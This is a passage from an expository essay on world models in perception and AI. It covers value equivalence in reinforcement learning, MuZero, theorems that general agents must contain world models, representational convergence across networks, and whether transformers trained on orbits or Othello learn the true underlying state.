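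Hoffman and colleagues reply that consistent responses can still mislead. In one of their examples, an animal sees red both when there is very little of a resource and when there is a great deal, so it can't tell which is the case. But Edelman claimed only that the animal would reliably recognise members of the same category. On similarity, Hoffman and colleagues report that smooth perceptual systems died out in hundreds of thousands of simulations when they competed with systems tuned to payoffs. However, Berke and colleagues found that the outcome can reverse when agents have several different tasks.

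The psychologist Barton Anderson gave another reason for an animal to perceive relations correctly. An animal with the wrong amount of salt in its body needs to know whether it has too much or too little. If it perceives only that its state is "bad", it won't know whether to eat salt or avoid it. Hoffman and colleagues answer that the animal can try something and notice whether things improve. They add that it can learn to eat eggs and avoid poison ivy without knowing anything about vitamins. Both points are correct, so Anderson's argument doesn't prove that an animal must perceive amounts. But being able to tell too much from too little still helps, because an animal that has to guess may make the problem worse before it makes it better.

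Hoffman and colleagues also deny that animals need to know true causes. A computer user can edit a photograph without understanding the machine, and an animal likewise only has to predict the results of its actions. But the user does know that dragging an icon to the bin deletes a file and that dragging it across the desktop doesn't, which is true causal knowledge about the computer even though it leaves out the circuits.

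Prakash and colleagues' wider claim, that no object in space and time has any causal power, is also hard to reconcile with an argument from evolution, which is about organisms that eat, compete and reproduce. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* calls the theory self-contradictory. Prakash and colleagues can answer that they need only the abstract form of Darwin's theory, in which things of any kind vary, copy themselves and succeed at different rates. But even this form requires payoffs that depend on the state of the world, and Hoffman's conclusions about perception rest on assumptions about those payoffs.

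## How much of the world must a model capture to do its tasks well?

The frog among the salt pools makes one choice and gets its reward. Many other tasks take a series of choices, which an agent can plan in advance if it has a model that predicts where its actions will lead. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, has exact results about how much such a model can leave out or get wrong before the plans get worse. Some show that a model can be wrong about most of its domain and still produce perfect plans, while others show that an agent that is good at enough tasks must contain an accurate model. These results are compatible because they assume different sets of tasks.

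*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term *world model* to simulators, video generators and much else. For planning, a world model is a representation of a domain's states and how they change.

### Planning with a model

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with four positions, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. Its state is the situation it is in, which for now is just its position. At each step it takes one of two actions, moving left or right, and it stays where it is if it runs into an end wall. Each step has a reward, which is 1 if the robot begins the step in position 4, where there is a charger, and 0 otherwise.

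A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy's value function gives, for each state, the total reward the robot can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. A robot that always moves right will stay in position 4 once it gets there, so the value of position 4 is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

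A planner can find these values with the Bellman update, which takes any guess v about the values and replaces it with a better one:

new v(s) = r(s, a) + γ × the average of v(s′).

Here a is the action the policy chooses in state s, r(s, a) is the reward, and the average covers every possible next state s′, weighted by its probability. The table shows what happens if the robot always moves right and the first guess is zero everywhere.

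| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After 2 updates | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| After 3 updates | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| True values | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Repeated updates approach the true values from any first guess, and the planner can then compare policies. Always moving left has the values 0, 0, 0 and 1, so always moving right is better from every position.

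The update requires the rewards and the probabilities of the next states, which together make up the model. A robot that doesn't know them has to learn them from experience. Errors in what it learns affect its plans only if they change the results of the updates.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into a definition. Let Π be a set of policies and V a set of functions that assign a number to each state. Two models are value equivalent for Π and V if

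T_π v = T̃_π v for every policy π in Π and every function v in V,

where T_π v is the result of the Bellman update under one model and T̃_π v is the result under the other. If a learned model is value equivalent to the true one, it is just as good for any planning that uses only those policies and functions.

Such a model can be badly wrong about what will happen. When the robot moves right from position 2, it always arrives in position 3, which has a value of 1. Suppose a learned model predicts that the robot will jump to position 1 with probability 4/7 or to position 4 with probability 3/7. The average value of the next state is 4/7 × 0.25 + 3/7 × 2 = 1, so the update gives the same result. The error affects the result only when the planner also evaluates the policy of always moving left. That policy's values for the four positions are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the average value after moving right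 from position 2 is 0 under the true model and 3/7 under the false one.

Adding policies or functions can therefore rule out acceptable models but never makes others acceptable. The true model always remains acceptable. Adding a function rules out no more models if it is a weighted sum of functions already in the set, because a model that gives the right averages for those functions also gives the right average for their weighted sum.

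With enough independent functions and policies, only the true model is left. Moving right from position 2 has four unknown probabilities, one for each possible next position, and each independent function supplies one equation about them. Four such functions therefore determine all four probabilities. The policies of always moving left and always moving right cover both actions. In general, for an environment with S states and A actions and known rewards, Grimm and colleagues prove that m independent policies and k independent functions leave at most

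S × (SA − mk)

free numbers in the model. For the corridor with both policies this is 4 × (8 − 2k), which reaches zero when k = 4.

More uses can push a model toward the truth, but a planner rarely needs a model that gives correct value updates for every possible function. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the learned model give each policy its true value function, which is what repeated value updates converge to. Many different models can usually meet this requirement, even when it covers all policies, yet it is still strong enough for planning. If a model gives the right values for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), then the best policy according to the model is also the best in reality. Without further information about the environment, the planner can't safely leave out any deterministic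 policy, because it might be the only optimal one and the model might undervalue it.

### A corridor with a screen

Suppose the corridor also has a screen that shows ten pictures in a fixed, repeating order, and one of them is a cat. The robot's full state now includes both its position and the current picture, so there are 40 states. For each state and each of the two actions, a complete model must give the probabilities of 40 next states. Since each set of 40 probabilities must add up to 1, the model has 3,120 free numbers. A model with only the four positions has 24 free numbers.

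If the reward still depends on position alone, a robot with the four-state model will plan exactly as well as one with the complete model. So will a robot whose model includes the pictures but gets their order wrong. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that if the values of the relevant policies don't depend on some part of the state, such as the background of an image, a proper value equivalent model can predict that part wrongly. The original definition doesn't allow this when V contains all functions, because one of those functions is 1 when the screen shows the cat and 0 otherwise.

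Even here, the four-state model can't evaluate a policy of moving right only while the cat is showing, because the value of that policy depends on when the cat will appear. But no policy of this kind is better than always moving right, so the robot loses nothing. Evaluating every policy correctly is sufficient for good planning, but it isn't always necessary.

The four-state model is inadequate for a second task, in which the robot earns 1 point for each step it begins in position 4 while the cat is showing and loses 1 point for each step it begins there during any other picture. With the complete model, the robot can wait nearby and enter position 4 just as the cat appears, earning 1 point every ten steps. To do this, it needs to distinguish all ten pictures, because it uses the current picture to work out how long to wait. The four-state model can record only an average reward for position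 4, which is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8 points per step if the robot has sampled the pictures evenly. A robot that plans with this model will avoid position 4 and earn nothing. More experience won't help unless the robot starts tracking the pictures.

A change in how the task is scored can have a similar effect. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, describe an environment with one state and two actions. One action always yields nothing. Repeating the other yields a total that ranges from −2 to 2, with an average of 0. A model in which both actions yield nothing is proper value equivalent, because it gives every policy the right average. It is good enough for an agent that cares only about averages, but an agent that wants to avoid losses needs to know that the second action is risky. Kastner and colleagues prove that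 proper value equivalence guarantees the best plan only for agents whose preferences depend on the average alone.

A complete model is adequate for more tasks, but the usual reason for learning a less complete one is limited capacity. A small model that has to predict everything in the corridor might use most of its capacity on the pictures. Grimm and colleagues trained some models of restricted size to predict the next state as accurately as possible, and others to give the right Bellman updates. The tasks included moving through four connected rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole. The models trained on updates generally led to better policies, especially when the models were small.

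### What MuZero learns

MuZero, a program from Google DeepMind, plans with a model of roughly this kind. It learns the model itself, whereas its predecessor AlphaZero planned with the actual rules of each game. MuZero reached a superhuman level at Go, chess and shogi, and set records on Atari video games.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes how the program MuZero works. One part of its neural network turns the current observation into a list of numbers (the latent state). Another part takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state. A third part estimates the value of a latent state and how promising each action is (the policy prior). To choose an action, MuZero searches through possible sequences of actions inside the learned model, concentrating on actions with a high policy prior.

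MuZero learns to match the rewards it received, estimates of value based on later rewards, and the choices its own search made. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that nothing in this training directly checks the predicted next state. MuZero doesn't have to be able to reconstruct the board or screen from its latent states. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training error also limits how far its model can be from proper value equivalence.

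Jinke He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents to test how accurate their learned models were. The agents learned to balance a pole, land a simulated spacecraft or play the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards over the next step or two almost perfectly, but errors grew as the predictions extended further ahead, even when an agent followed its usual policy. Errors were larger for sequences of actions the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This is a serious weakness for planning, because a model that underestimates the value of a good policy won't help the agent find it.

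The researchers then made the agents search without the policy prior. With the true model, this kind of search can work well given enough time. With the learned model, it failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout, and did much worse in the pole task than with the true model. The prior seems to help partly by keeping the search among familiar actions, where the learned model is more accurate. So the same learned model can be adequate with one method of search and inadequate with another, as we would expect from Parker's account of adequacy.

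The three tasks were fairly simple and had no randomness, and the findings may not apply to programs that add other training goals. But they show that training a model for value equivalence doesn't ensure even approximate value equivalence for policies unlike the ones it learned from. MuZero's model has this limitation too, but its search method discourages it from choosing such policies.

### When competence requires a model

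A robot that plans with the four-state model fails the second task in the corridor. But an agent that doesn't plan might be good at many tasks without an accurate model, by learning a separate habit for each one. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour could arise this way, without explicit representations, because the world is its own best model. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind limit how well an agent can perform without at least an implicit model.

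In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that must keep making good decisions as its environment changes. Suppose a forager must decide whether to eat mushrooms without seeing or smelling them. Eating a poisonous one loses 100 points, and refusing an edible one loses 1. In the home forest, where 202 mushrooms in 1,000 are poisonous, the forager should refuse. Now suppose someone replaces a random share of the mushrooms with edible ones and tells the forager how large the share is. The forager should keep refusing until the share reaches 95.1 per cent, and then start eating. An observer who knows the penalties and sees the forager switch at that point can calculate that 20.2 per cent of the original mushrooms were poisonous. The forager need not have thought of this number, but to switch at the right point, it must have the equivalent information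 in some form.

Richens and Everitt prove that an observer can extend this method to everything that affects the agent's reward. The agent's decisions under enough different changes let the observer recover a causal model, which specifies what influences what and with what probabilities. For example, a forager who still decides well after someone paints all the caps dark must have learned, in effect, that a dark cap doesn't make a mushroom safe.

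The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the things that determine its reward, and that the best decision depends on the environment. It also assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred and decides well under every local change, meaning a change to one variable that does not depend on the values of the others, and under every random mixture of such changes. The result can fail in rare, finely balanced environments. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the loss, and the observer may miss weak causal influences. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions under such changes.

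In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment the same and vary the goal. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its probabilities don't change. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

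The proof uses goals that make the agent bet on what will happen. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels slip, so that moving right from position 2 works only 80 per cent of the time. The robot must try this move ten times, after betting on either at most k successes or more than k. The chance of more than 7 successes is 68 per cent, and the chance of more than 8 is 38 per cent. A perfect agent will therefore bet on "more" when k is 7 and on "at most" when k is 8. An observer who sees it switch there can infer that the move works about 80 per cent of the time.

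If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the observer's estimate of it, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.8 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the largest possible error is about 0.19 at depth 11, 0.06 at depth 101 and 0.006 at depth 10,001. But for a rare event that happens once in 1,000 tries, the largest possible error at depth 101 is about 0.0047, nearly five times the event's probability. So an agent can meet the standard without knowing whether such an event ever happens.

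A short-sighted agent can act optimally without an accurate model of the world. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only pursues goals it must achieve on the next step, an observer can't infer anything about the transition probabilities from its policy, even if the policy is optimal. A robot at position 2 whose goal is to be in position 3 on the next step only has to know that moving right is more likely to get it there than moving left. It will make the same choice whether its wheels slip 20 or 70 per cent of the time.

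Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved a version of the theorem that requires only good average performance and also covers agents that choose at random.

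### What the theorems leave open

The goals in these proofs are rather artificial. People don't normally ask a robot to bet on how often its wheels will slip, and a robot that wins such bets unsurprisingly has information about slipping. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) shows that a much smaller and simpler set of goals is enough, and that the result holds even for agents that can't see which state they are in. But such an agent can do as well as possible by placing its first bet correctly and then moving at random, so it may achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes remarks that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

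Nayebi states explicitly that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. The theorems are therefore compatible with value equivalence. Richens and colleagues assume competence at goals that mention any part of the state, and in the corridor these include being in position 4 when the cat appears. A robot that is good at all such goals needs the pictures, but a robot whose goals concern only position can do without them.

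It is also unclear how many agents meet the assumption. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent is suboptimal and acts only on the current state, then for any failure rate below 100 per cent, there is a long enough goal on which the agent will exceed that rate. They therefore give a separate guarantee for each transition, which depends only on how well the agent does at goals that test that transition. For instance, an agent that completes tasks on websites might need an accurate model of what happens when it logs in, but could be completely wrong about pages it never uses. A practical drawback is that their procedure compares the agent's implied estimate with the true probability, which someone must already know.

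The theorems concern information that an observer can extract from an agent's policy. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses a world model to plan. An enormous table of right actions, like the huge list of mushrooms, would pass the same test even if no part of it stood for the slipperiness of the floor. Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether any part of it stands for such a feature.

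### Do different networks come to represent things alike?

Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same set of tasks, and neither keeps distinctions it doesn't need, they must make the same distinctions wherever these matter for their decisions. They may still encode the distinctions differently. Real neural networks don't meet these conditions exactly, but researchers can measure whether networks trained differently represent things in similar ways.

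In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as vision models and language models get larger, they agree more with each other about which things are similar. They hypothesize that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. One reason they suggest is that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, which is the same kind of narrowing that occurs with value equivalence.

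Their main measure uses a set of captioned pictures. For each picture-caption pair, it finds the ten pictures the vision model represents as most similar to that picture, and the ten captions the language model represents as most similar to that caption. The score is the proportion of pairs that appear on both lists.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the score depends heavily on how many pairs there are to choose from. With 1,024 pairs, as in the original study, one vision model and one language model scored 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. With 15 million pairs, they scored 0.008. In a small set, both models may match one car with another because there are few cars. In a large set, the vision model may pick out cars photographed from the same angle while the language model picks out captions about the same make of car.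 Pairs of vision models did not show this decline. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree about broad categories but not about finer similarities. They also found that agreement with vision models has stopped rising as language models improve.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores are higher for larger networks even if the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks raise the score expected by chance, and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers among which to find the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which items were paired, to see what scores unrelated data would produce. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the models still agreed to a significant extent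 about which items are near neighbours. Koepke and colleagues think that this remaining agreement is also about broad categories, since with only about 1,000 items even the nearest neighbours are not very close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly found that agreement weakens as the criterion gets stricter.

Other results are more favourable. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models agree even on subtle distinctions that match human judgments. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence between world models that learned the same environment, although it depended on their architecture.

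*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identifies, for each word, the direction in a network's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately lines up these directions in a language model with those in a vision model. When the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both images and text, that model named a different object in that region. This shows that the matching directions have matching effects, which a similarity score alone could not show. But the model that handles both had also learned from text, which may account for some of the match.

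Networks can also be alike for reasons unrelated to reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of different sizes and found that untrained ones, with random weights, were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612. These scores should be read with some caution because they use CKA, a similarity measure that Gröger and colleagues found can be high even for unrelated networks. Still, they suggest that a shared architecture accounts for part of the similarity. Among the trained models, agreement was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

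*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations align, but argues that they couldn't converge on what Huh and colleagues describe as a model of reality, because that isn't itself a representation. Huh and colleagues could answer that representations can still come to share a structure with the world, as a map does. But agreement between networks wouldn't establish that their representations do, because the networks could have learned the same mistakes from human data.

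## Can a network predict well without the right model inside?

Networks that make the same predictions need not have learned the same model. Suppose a learner sees three pairs of numbers, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The rule y = x fits them exactly, but so does

y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any number c, because the last term is zero at all three points. At x = 4 the first rule gives 4 and the second gives 4 + 6c, which could be any number at all. A similar term will fit any finite set of data, so data alone never single out one rule. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

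Two models can also agree on every further case of the same sort and still differ on other questions. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which let him predict its position very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For a single planet going round a much heavier star, both accounts give the same positions forever. But suppose the star suddenly lost half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit would then be moving just fast enough to escape, as Newton's law implies, while the circle that fits its past positions would go on predicting its return.

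### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested which kind of model a neural network learns from planets' positions. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a star 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, and recorded the positions either weekly or every six months. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones. The network had 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the data contained 20 billion tokens (the units a transformer reads).

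On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. Planets don't move far between most observations, so even always guessing that the planet had stayed put would score about 0.998, going by the errors that Vafa and colleagues report. But the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of the stay-put guess, and still about 1,000 times smaller when it predicted 100 steps ahead.

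Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small set of new examples. They gave it the true force on each planet of our solar system at 1 per cent of the recorded times, and it predicted the force at the other times poorly.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not include distance.

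The five formulas do not show that the network had learned five laws of gravity. All the predictions came from one fine-tuned network, and the samples were drawn at random from the same pool. If the predictions followed no simple law, a search for short formulas would probably find a different one for each sample. Vafa and colleagues claim only that the network behaves as if it used different laws.

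For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the forces well, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. This learner arguably had an unfair advantage. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so no network could work it out from positions. They reduced this problem by including the true force at two moments from every test system in the training examples, which left distance as the only thing that varied. In the test on our own solar system, they also rescaled each planet's forces so that its mass made no difference, and the network still did badly.

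### The inductive bias probe

A network might fail at predicting forces for reasons peculiar to that task, so Vafa and colleagues also used a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt when several rules fit the data. A learner with the right world model should tend to adopt rules that depend only on the state of the world, whatever the new task is.

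One of their tests used a corridor with five positions. An agent starts in position 1 and at each step moves right, moves left or stays put. A network learns to predict the next move from the moves so far, without any information about positions. The probe then goes as follows:

1. Give each of the five positions a label of 0 or 1 by tossing a coin.
2. Take 100 sequences of moves, and label each one according to the position where it ends.
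3. Fine-tune a copy of the network to predict these labels.
4. Record the labels that this copy predicts for other sequences.
5. Repeat with new coin tosses and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

The important result is which sequences the copies treat alike. No single prediction counts as right or wrong, because 100 examples might not include every position. The table below shows invented predictions from four copies.

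| Moves | Final position | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, right, left, right | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If φ(x) is the state that a sequence x leads to, and m(x) is the label that a copy predicts for it, the two measures are

respecting state = the probability that m(x) = m(x′), when φ(x) = φ(x′)

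distinguishing state = the probability that m(x) ≠ m(x′), when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

The first two sequences end in the same position, and three of the four copies give them the same label, so the first measure is 0.75. The third sequence ends in a different position. Pairing it with each of the first two gives eight cases across the four copies, and the labels differ in three of them, so the second measure is 0.375. Both measures are needed because a network that always predicted the label 1 would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second. A network that based its labels only on position would still give two different positions the same label half the time, because the labels are set by coin flips. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

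In the five-position corridor, every network's top prediction was a legal move 100 per cent of the time. But the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, did better, with 0.78 and 0.92.

For orbits, the state consists of masses, positions and velocities, and the labels are numbers calculated from the state. The probe checks whether the network and a learner with access to the true state treat the same pairs of orbits as similar. They often didn't. The network made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

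### Othello without a board

The board game Othello had already become a standard test of whether networks learn world models. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer on lists of legal Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a board. The researchers then trained a decoder, a small separate program that predicts the state of the board from the network's internal activity. (This is usually called a probe, but "decoder" avoids confusion with the inductive bias probe.) The decoder recovered the board accurately. When the researchers altered the internal activity as if a disc had changed colour, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered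 board.

The first successful decoder was nonlinear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a decoder might be computing the board itself rather than reading it from the network. Linear decoders, which can only take weighted sums, are much less able to do this, but they had worked badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they work well if they classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player to move, instead of as black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested larger types of model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and also found evidence that they learn the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also treats the original network as having learned an internal model of the game.

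*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Vafa and others of a network trained on real championship games. The network would predict a move after one series of moves but reject it after another series that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. A network trained on random games did not have these problems, perhaps because random play leads to a much wider range of boards. Cao and colleagues found that the original kind of network, trained on 20 million random games, gives illegal moves a total probability of at most about 7 per cent, even late in the game.

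In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues applied the inductive bias probe to five types of network trained on Othello. The networks' top choices were legal moves at least about 90 per cent of the time, and over 99 per cent according to the detailed results. Yet the transformer scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards often had some discs wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true board.

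The probe showed the same pattern. The transformer scored 0.63 for telling apart boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves. All five types of network had a similar gap.

### Why the wrong board is good enough

Training for next-move prediction scores a network only on the probabilities it gives to the next move. Suppose a board has four legal moves, and moves in the training games were chosen at random. The best prediction is a probability of 1/4 for each. Another board with the same four legal moves has the same best prediction, even if a disc in the corner is a different colour. Getting that disc right doesn't improve the network's prediction on this move, just as modelling details that value equivalence lets a planner ignore doesn't help the planner.

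But the corner disc may affect which moves are legal ten turns later, so tracking it can still help the network predict later moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces how this affects training. A transformer can learn to represent a square at a given point in the game because the square helps predict the next move, because later steps use what the network computed at this point, or because the network uses the same parameters at every step and representing the square is useful at other steps.

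Rofin and colleagues measured how much each of these three effects contributed as an Othello network learned. For squares that affected the next legal moves, the combined effect was strong, and a large part of it came from the benefit to predicting the next move. For the remaining squares, that benefit was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two effects still led the network to represent them. As a result, linear decoders could recover these squares, but less accurately than the ones that mattered for the next move.

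A network can contain information about the board that has little influence on new learning, which helps to reconcile the decoders' results with those of the inductive bias probe. A decoder tests whether the information is present in the network's activity, but much of what is present may have little effect on what the network does. The decoder's result also depends on how the researcher describes the board, as the switch from "black" to "mine" showed. The inductive bias probe tests whether the network relies on the board when it learns something new, and its result is the same however the researcher describes the board.

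One weakness of the probe is that its scores depend on how many examples the copies learn from. With 10 examples, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing it, but with 500 it scored 0.58 and 0.85.

It is also unclear whether the probe predicts how well a network will learn new tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on three tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which colour has more discs. They combined the two probe scores into a ratio, the first divided by one minus the second, and concluded that networks with better probe results did better on these tasks. They report the sizes of the correlations, between 0.46 and 0.97, but not whether they are positive or negative. Recalculating them from the published scores gives the same sizes, but a higher ratio goes with lower accuracy on all three tasks. Much of this is due to one untrained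 network, which scored 0.99 for telling boards apart because its answers were erratic. The correlations are still negative among the five trained networks, although five is too few to conclude much.

The transformer's results also support this. Learning to predict moves left its score for respecting state almost unchanged and lowered its score for distinguishing state from 0.84 to 0.62, but raised its accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75 to 96 per cent. The transformer had evidently learned much about the board that the probe did not detect.

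### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues designed it. Vafa and colleagues had divided each position coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers that starts out random, so at first bin 3,500 is no more like bin 3,501 than like bin 12. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours.

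Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned a map of space. The best linear decoder could recover a bin's true coordinate from its list of numbers with an R² of 0.86. A circular orbit plotted with the decoded coordinates came out as four fuzzy clusters. The force of gravity depends on distance, and a network can hardly calculate distances without a good map. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might have stored a better map in a nonlinear form.

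To see what a good map requires, they trained small networks on simple waves and varied the number of bins, V, and the number of training tokens, D. The error in the map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, a network with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes the positions coarser.

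The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so it doesn't have to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because a network predicting many steps ahead has to use its own predictions as input, and its small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks using plain numbers predicted better than networks using bins, whatever the amount of training data.

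These networks still did not represent forces precisely until Liu and colleagues also limited how many past positions they could use. Newton's law needs only two. If a is the planet's acceleration and Δt is the time between observations, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + a × Δt².

For example, suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1 around a star, G times the star's mass is also 1, and Δt = 0.2. One time step ago the planet was at (0.980, −0.199). It is now at (1, 0), so its acceleration is (−1, 0), towards the star. The formula gives (0.980, 0.199) as the next position, which is correct to three decimal places. Without the last term it would give (1.020, 0.199), where the planet would be if it carried on in a straight line.

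Liu and colleagues compared networks that used the planet's last 2 positions with networks that used its last 100. They tested how well linear decoders could recover the force on the planet and the shape of its elliptical orbit. The table gives the R² for each.

| Positions the network can use | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |

The network with a long context represents the orbit as Kepler did, and the one with a short context represents it as Newton did. The Keplerian network also predicts better, because fitting an ellipse to many positions is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two.

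The reply answers only part of the original challenge. In Liu and colleagues' data the star always has the same mass, so the current position is enough to determine the acceleration. In Vafa and colleagues' data the star's mass varies, and a network would need at least three positions to infer the mass, so the context of two that produced the most precise forces would not work there. Liu and colleagues also relied on decoders and did not run the inductive bias probe, so they did not test whether their Newtonian network learns new tasks about forces more easily. Finally, they chose two positions because they already knew Newton's law, and someone looking for an unknown law would not know which limit to impose.

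### Is the Keplerian model wrong?

Liu and colleagues describe the Keplerian network as a curve-fitter that has in effect memorised the kind of data it learned from. This seems too harsh, because the network can compute the right ellipse for orbits that were not in its training data. In the real solar system an ellipse would be an idealisation, since the planets pull on one another, but in these simulations nothing disturbs the planet and its orbit is exactly an ellipse. The Keplerian model is therefore correct about the planet's path, though it does not represent why the planet follows it.

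Such a model is better described as limited in what it gets right than as wrong. It is adequate for forecasting positions, and better at that than the Newtonian network, but inadequate for working out what would happen if the star lost mass or a second star arrived. The Othello networks that produce faulty boards are different, because a board with a white disc where there should be a black one is false about that square.

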